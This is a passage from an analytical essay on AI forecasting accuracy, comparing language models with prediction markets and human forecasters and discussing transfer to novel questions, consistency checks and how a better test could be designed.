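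A model with web search can find the market price even if the prompt leaves it out. The Financial Times tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, which are among the most heavily forecast events in the world, and the system matched the market. Good Judgment notes that, in its explanation for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Using such evidence is sensible if the aim is an accurate forecast, but the resulting score is a poor guide to how well the system would forecast a provincial election that nobody is betting on.

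Even in an obscure market, it can be hard for AI to forecast more accurately than the market price. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a week before each earnings call, on 856 Kalshi markets about whether the company would use a particular word.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, question only | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.1, with news | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.1, with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
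| GPT-5.1, with both and the market price | 0.167 |
| GPT-5.1, told to start from the price and revise it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| Blend of 70% market price and 30% revised forecast | 0.139 |

The documents helped a good deal, especially the transcript, but the model remained well behind the traders until it saw their price. Its revisions then made the price slightly worse on average. The blend did better than either source, for a reason that holds for any two forecasts. If the crowd's forecast c has weight λ and the model's forecast P has weight 1 − λ, then:

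blend's score = λ × crowd's score + (1 − λ) × model's score − λ(1 − λ) × average of (c − P)²

The last term is the benefit of disagreement between the model and the market. It is about 0.003 here, enough to outweigh the model's weaker score, but the blend beat the market by only 0.001. If a model copied the market price exactly, this term would be zero, and the model would add nothing for someone who already had the price.

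### Uncertain markets

Models do best against the market when its price is near 50%. In the test by Lee and colleagues, which left prices out of the prompt, seven of ten models with search were more accurate than the market price when it was between 40% and 60%. All ten were much less accurate than the market when the price was above 90% or below 10%. When Claude Opus 4.5's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points, the forecast was closer to the outcome in 81% of 68 cases on the near-even markets, but in only 20% of 81 cases on the markets with extreme prices.

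Other work shows a similar but weaker pattern. Kim and colleagues looked at 70 markets where the price and GPT-5.1's revision of it fell on opposite sides of 50%. GPT-5.1 scored better than the market in 22 of the 38 cases with prices between 50% and 70%, which could be luck, and in 6 of the other 32. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market where the price was least certain. Performance relative to the market differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain prices across all entries, but by only 0.013 among the strongest 90.

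A price near 50% measures uncertainty, not salience. A Senate race with millions of dollars in trading and a minor chess match with a few thousand can both be priced at 50%, and a famous incumbent and an unknown one can both be at 97%. The results by price therefore do not show whether models improve relative to people as public attention falls.

Uncertainty alone does not give a model an advantage either. If q is the true probability of an event, c the market price and P the model's forecast, the expected crowd-anchored score is:

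(c − q)² − (P − q)²

The unavoidable uncertainty, q(1 − q), cancels out, so a model beats the market on average only where its forecast is closer to the true probability than the price is. If the price and the true probability are both 50%, nobody can beat the market on average. Thin trading is one possible cause of inaccurate prices, and new markets may often start near 50% for lack of trades, but Lee and colleagues did not separate thinly traded markets priced near 50% from busy ones.

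Claude's advantage on the near-even markets is large enough to be somewhat suspicious. It improved on the market's Brier score by about 0.075. Even a perfect forecaster could do that only if the prices were typically at least 27 percentage points from the true probability. The test was a backtest with date-limited web searches, which often let later information through. By the leakage formula given earlier, a leak that moved a 50% forecast 16% of the way to the outcome would produce the same gain. Leakage through search is not the full explanation, though, because GPT-5.2 also beat newly opened markets without search, and by slightly more than with it.

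### Claims of trading profits

If people price neglected markets badly, a good AI forecaster should be able to make money there. Some developers say theirs have. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's founder described turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that FutureSearch's founder described beating the stock market by 25%. The author believes them, but both companies sell AI forecasts, and the article includes no trading records. Developers whose bots lost money also have less reason to mention it at a conference.

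Even a verified profit would be weak evidence about neglected questions. A bot can profit by reacting to news a few seconds before other traders, without having better judgement about anything obscure. Small markets also limit winnings. A typical Polymarket market draws only a few thousand dollars, so to make $2 million a bot would need to win in many markets of that size or in some much larger ones. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat the result because, he said, his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and similar bots were now competing for the rest. If he is right, AI systems increasingly set the prices in those markets, and comparing an AI with "the crowd" partly means comparing it with other AIs.

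## Whether tested accuracy carries over to novel situations

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard where four leading AI models estimate the chances of disasters that have never happened. In September 2026, their median forecast was a 6% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of the world's population by the end of 2050. Nobody has a track record of forecasting such events. The institute argues that the forecasts should be taken seriously partly because AI systems have done well on ForecastBench questions about things like share prices, elections and riots.

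Anyone who asks an AI about an untested kind of question is relying on a similar inference.

### The argument for trust

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI forecasters match skilled people on the questions that researchers have tested.
2. They do this with general skills, such as finding evidence and working out how often similar events happen.
3. They will therefore do well in novel situations too.

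The premise about matching skilled people is well supported, although the ForecastBench comparison still relies on human forecasts from 2024. But skilled people are far from perfect. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that someone would get the superforecasters' score of 68.9 out of 100 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

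Parity is also an average over a particular mix of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that, in the ForecastBench question bank it examined, 96% of the security and defence questions came from ACLED and about half of the Polymarket questions were about sport. A system could do well on these and still be poor at forecasting coups or treaty negotiations. Paleka and colleagues accept that a skewed test can still be useful. ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, contains a disproportionate number of dog breeds, yet what models learn from it carries over to other images. They see little evidence so far that performance on forecasting benchmarks carries over in the same way.

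Some of the best evidence on whether models' forecasting skills are general comes from simulated worlds. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to forecast events in a simulated city, the strategy game FreeCiv and a simulated epidemic. These worlds have no news coverage, so the models had only a written report on each. The researchers saved each world at the forecast date and replayed it, usually 1,000 times, with different random events, so they could compare each forecast with the event's true probability instead of a single outcome.

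Models that did well in these worlds also tended to do well on benchmarks of real questions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. Some models are better at most things, and after adjusting for general capability, the researchers could not rule out a correlation of zero with any of the three benchmarks.

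Model rankings can also agree across settings even when every model does badly in one of them. In the city game, 17 of the 24 models beat a base-rate forecast on events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, but none did in FreeCiv. The best model's average squared distance from the true probability in FreeCiv was 0.103, compared with 0.074 for the base rate. The base rate had an advantage because it came from other games that the models had not seen, and the researchers ran the models on low reasoning settings. Still, a model's success in one unfamiliar game was a poor guide to its success in the other.

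Human forecasting skill does not always transfer either. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who forecast AI's technical progress well have done much worse on politics and culture. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Most of its technical predictions came true, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. Extending a steady trend worked for computing power but not for politics.

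The best argument for trusting forecasts about new situations is that these situations usually have familiar parts. Even if no country has ever ratified a particular kind of treaty, a forecaster can still count the votes in parliament and check how often governments lose such votes. By this argument, a forecast deserves more trust when more of the answer comes from the familiar parts.

### The argument against trust

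The opposing argument also has two premises:

1. AI forecasters' accuracy depends on news coverage and past cases.
2. Novel situations lack both.
3. Accuracy will therefore fall in novel situations.

The evidence on coverage is weak. Models without search did not get steadily worse on less-traded Polymarket questions, or on conflicts with fewer articles per event. The importance of past cases is easier to establish. Suppose a forecaster knows only how often an event happened in n independent comparable cases, and uses that share as the forecast. If the true probability is q each time, having so few cases worsens the expected Brier score by:

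q(1 − q) / n

When q is 0.3, the added error is about 0.01 with 20 past cases and 0.105 with two. With no past cases, the formula doesn't apply, and the forecaster has to decide which other events are similar enough to count.

Novel situations do not always lack coverage, since an unprecedented event can be the biggest story in the world. But a lack of precedents may be enough to reduce accuracy, so the argument's conclusion could be right even without the premise about coverage.

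People also forecast less accurately without precedents. In an earlier paper also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) had ten people forecast quantities such as the number of cities a FreeCiv civilisation would have. The group's combined forecast did about as well as assigning equal probability to every possible range. The pilot had only 24 questions, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone who distrusts an AI in a novel situation may have no better human forecast to use instead.

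### An obscure question and a novel one

Suppose someone asks whether the ferry to a small island will be cancelled on more than five days next February. Few people outside the island care, but the operator has 20 years of records, and the ferry was cancelled on more than five days in 6 of the 20 Februaries. A forecaster can start from 30% and adjust for a new ship or a stormy outlook. The most relevant evidence comes from ForecastBench's data-series questions, on which AI has done well compared with people. The conflict studies are relevant if the model is given the island's name but not the records.

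One forecasting question in summer 2026 was whether AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI progress gets a huge amount of coverage, but AI had never solved one of these problems. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance. AI has since solved one. This miss proves little alone, because events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Studies that sort questions by trading volume have little bearing on how well forecasters predict novel events, because they do not measure how many precedents a question has.

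A user deciding how much to trust a forecast would do better to ask how many comparable cases exist, whether the conditions behind them still hold, and whether the model can get the records. Going by the amount of news instead would lead the user to trust the forecast about mathematics more than the one about the ferry. Salience matters mainly because the records of a famous subject are more likely to have been published.

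### When a trend breaks

Past data can also mislead a forecaster when conditions change. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. Models received only the rising numbers, unlabelled, and forecast a range of values for later dates. More capable models tended to do worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When the numbers rose in a straight line before falling, more capable models tended to do better (+0.61). The more capable models seem to have recognised exponential growth and extended it too far.

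The researchers found the same pattern in unlabelled figures on COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, though they had chosen these episodes because the trend broke. Telling the models the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, but the models had probably read about how the pandemic went, and they could not have done so for a new disease. Labels made no difference for hyperinflation, though the models could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise Brazil's prices, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

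Later results from the same institute differ. Lee and colleagues found that more capable models forecast FreeCiv quantities better at every horizon, and that the models' upper estimates were too low. In historical US measles data, case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th-percentile forecasts 82% of the time, when they should do so at most 25% of the time. The earlier and later results could both be true if models usually underestimate growth but occasionally overshoot by so much that those errors dominate the average. It is therefore unclear whether greater capability helps when a trend breaks, but the models' ranges were badly calibrated in both studies.

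Yes-or-no questions can miss this problem. If a model assigns a 100% probability to prices at least doubling, its Brier score on that question is the same whether it forecasts that they will triple or rise a millionfold. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models in FreeCiv did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range forecasts of quantities.

### Conditional, causal and rare events

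In his November 2026 account of what remains untested, Alexander pays particular attention to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. He reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions but expected it to improve gradually. They were working on a new test that should give a better measure within a few months.

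Causal questions are harder to test because nobody can observe what would have happened after the opposite choice. Voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a Democratic win could be correlated with a later crash without causing it. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* makes this distinction for customers of its AI forecasts. One tool estimates what happens if the world turns out a certain way, and another estimates the effect of a choice the customer controls.

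Simulated worlds avoid this difficulty, and Lee and colleagues used them to test both kinds of question. In FreeCiv, they told models one true fact about what happened after the forecast date and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact mattered, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often changed them by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no more accurate than the originals.

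For the causal test, the researchers told models that part of a population would be vaccinated during an epidemic. All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Models did less well at forecasting the epidemic without a vaccine. Only 7 of 24 beat standard epidemic equations that used the same report, so better forecasts were possible from the information the models had.

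Models also overestimated rare events. Events in the city game with a true probability of 5% or less had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. Some overestimation was unavoidable because the researchers selected these events using true probabilities that the models couldn't see, and a forecaster who can't tell which events are rare will give many of them too high a chance. Sixteen of the 24 models still beat the base rate. The overestimation is a reason for caution about AI forecasts of catastrophes, but it doesn't show that the dashboard's 6% is too high.

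Randomised trials measure the effects of interventions, so they can be used to test causal forecasts in the real world. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models forecast trial results without internet access. It recommends repeating this across many settings to learn where such forecasts do well. Results for each setting would be more informative than a single score for causal forecasting, since a model might predict the effects of cash transfers well but those of a new kind of school badly.

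### Checks without a track record

A user can look for warning signs even when nobody has tested a model on similar questions. One method is to ask several related questions and see whether the answers fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tests ten logical rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. Another rule covers conditional forecasts:

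P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a claimant a 40% chance of becoming a town's chief, a 50% chance of violence if he does, and a 35% chance that both happen. The first two numbers imply a 20% chance of both, so at least one of the three must be wrong. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, often broke even the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. On 58% of the platform questions tested, its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite.

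Violations of some consistency rules correlate with accuracy more strongly than violations of others. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that violated the conditional rule more tended to be less accurate. The correlation between these violations and Brier scores was 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on news-based ones. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on platform questions and −0.36 on news-based ones.

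Consistent forecasts can still be wrong. A forecaster who always answers 50% will satisfy the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The researchers built a system that adjusted its answers to fit chosen rules, and it became more consistent on those rules without becoming reliably more accurate. On the catastrophe dashboard, the models' 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is below their 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause, as logic requires. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports forecasts from a panel of experts, who gave 2% and 4.2%. Both pairs of forecasts are consistent, but the models' estimate of the risk from AI is three times the experts'.

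Another check is to compare the forecast with a simple statistical rule, such as the share of past years in which the event happened. If the two are far apart, the model's explanation should include a specific reason. These rules can be hard to beat when good records exist. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it. But a rule based on past data cannot show that conditions have changed. If the model's forecast matches the rule's, the model may have used the same data. For an unprecedented event, two reasonable choices of which past events to compare it with could give very different probabilities.

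A user can also test a model by changing names or wording that shouldn't affect its forecast. If a forecast for Niger changes a lot when the prompt calls it "Country A" but keeps all the figures, the model is relying on what it associates with Niger. Lu found that models given the same news articles forecast worse when the prompt presented the task as a story. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that one prompt written by a superforecaster made forecasts significantly worse. Several other prompts seemed to improve accuracy, but none of those gains remained significant after statistical adjustment.

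Forecasts vary between runs, so it helps to first repeat the original prompt several times to measure that variation. A forecast that changes when a name is removed isn't necessarily faulty, because the name may carry useful information. Stable forecasts can also be wrong, as Llama's usually were when it constantly predicted escalation in Myanmar.

### A decisive test

A better test would vary attention and data separately. Researchers could write live questions in sets of four, all with the same form and time horizon. For example, each might ask whether a particular leader will still be in office in six months.

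| | Many comparable records | Few comparable records |
|---|---|---|
| **Much attention** | The governor of a large US state | The head of a new breakaway government |
| **Little attention** | The mayor of a small town | A town chief whose title is in dispute |

The groups would also need similar base rates, so researchers would have to include some governors and mayors who face close elections. Where no records exist, they could match questions using probabilities estimated by a separate panel of people. They should measure attention before the forecast date, for example by counting news articles and Wikipedia pageviews over the previous month. For the question about the disputed chief, they would have to pay someone local to find out the outcome.

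Researchers cannot assign public attention at random, but they can control what information a model receives. A study should therefore have each model answer every question with and without retrieval, and with and without the available records in the prompt. If obscure questions are harder only without the records, the problem is access to data. If obscure questions are still harder with the records, the model may be using the records badly, or the questions may be harder for everyone.

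To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need human and statistical forecasts to compare with the models' forecasts. Neglected questions have no market price, so researchers should pay the same number of people to forecast each question and hide their answers from the models. They should also record whether a model's searches found a market price it could copy.

Suppose 30% of questions resolve yes and squared errors vary as much as they do for a base-rate forecast. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.02 difference in Brier score between high- and low-attention questions, the test would need about 2,600 independent questions. It would need about 10,500 to have the same chance of detecting a 0.02 difference in the effect of attention between questions with many and few records. Comparing models with people on the same questions might take fewer, because some of the luck in how questions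 resolve affects both. But many questions depend on the same events, so researchers should also spread the test over several periods.

Nemkova proposes that researchers report results separately for subjects with low, medium and high media coverage, which requires no new data where coverage figures already exist. Researchers should also include each group's base-rate score and report rare events separately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example in which half the questions have a 5% base rate and half are coin tosses. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin tosses scores 0.125 overall. A forecaster who has no skill on rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses scores about 0.10, and looks better because lower scores are better.

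Novelty needs to be measured separately from the number of records, since a question can have few records only because nobody kept them. Several judges could rate how closely each situation resembles past cases before anyone makes a forecast. Researchers could then check whether accuracy falls as the resemblance weakens, and whether it falls faster for models or for people. Applying the result to an event with no real precedent would still mean extrapolating beyond the cases tested.
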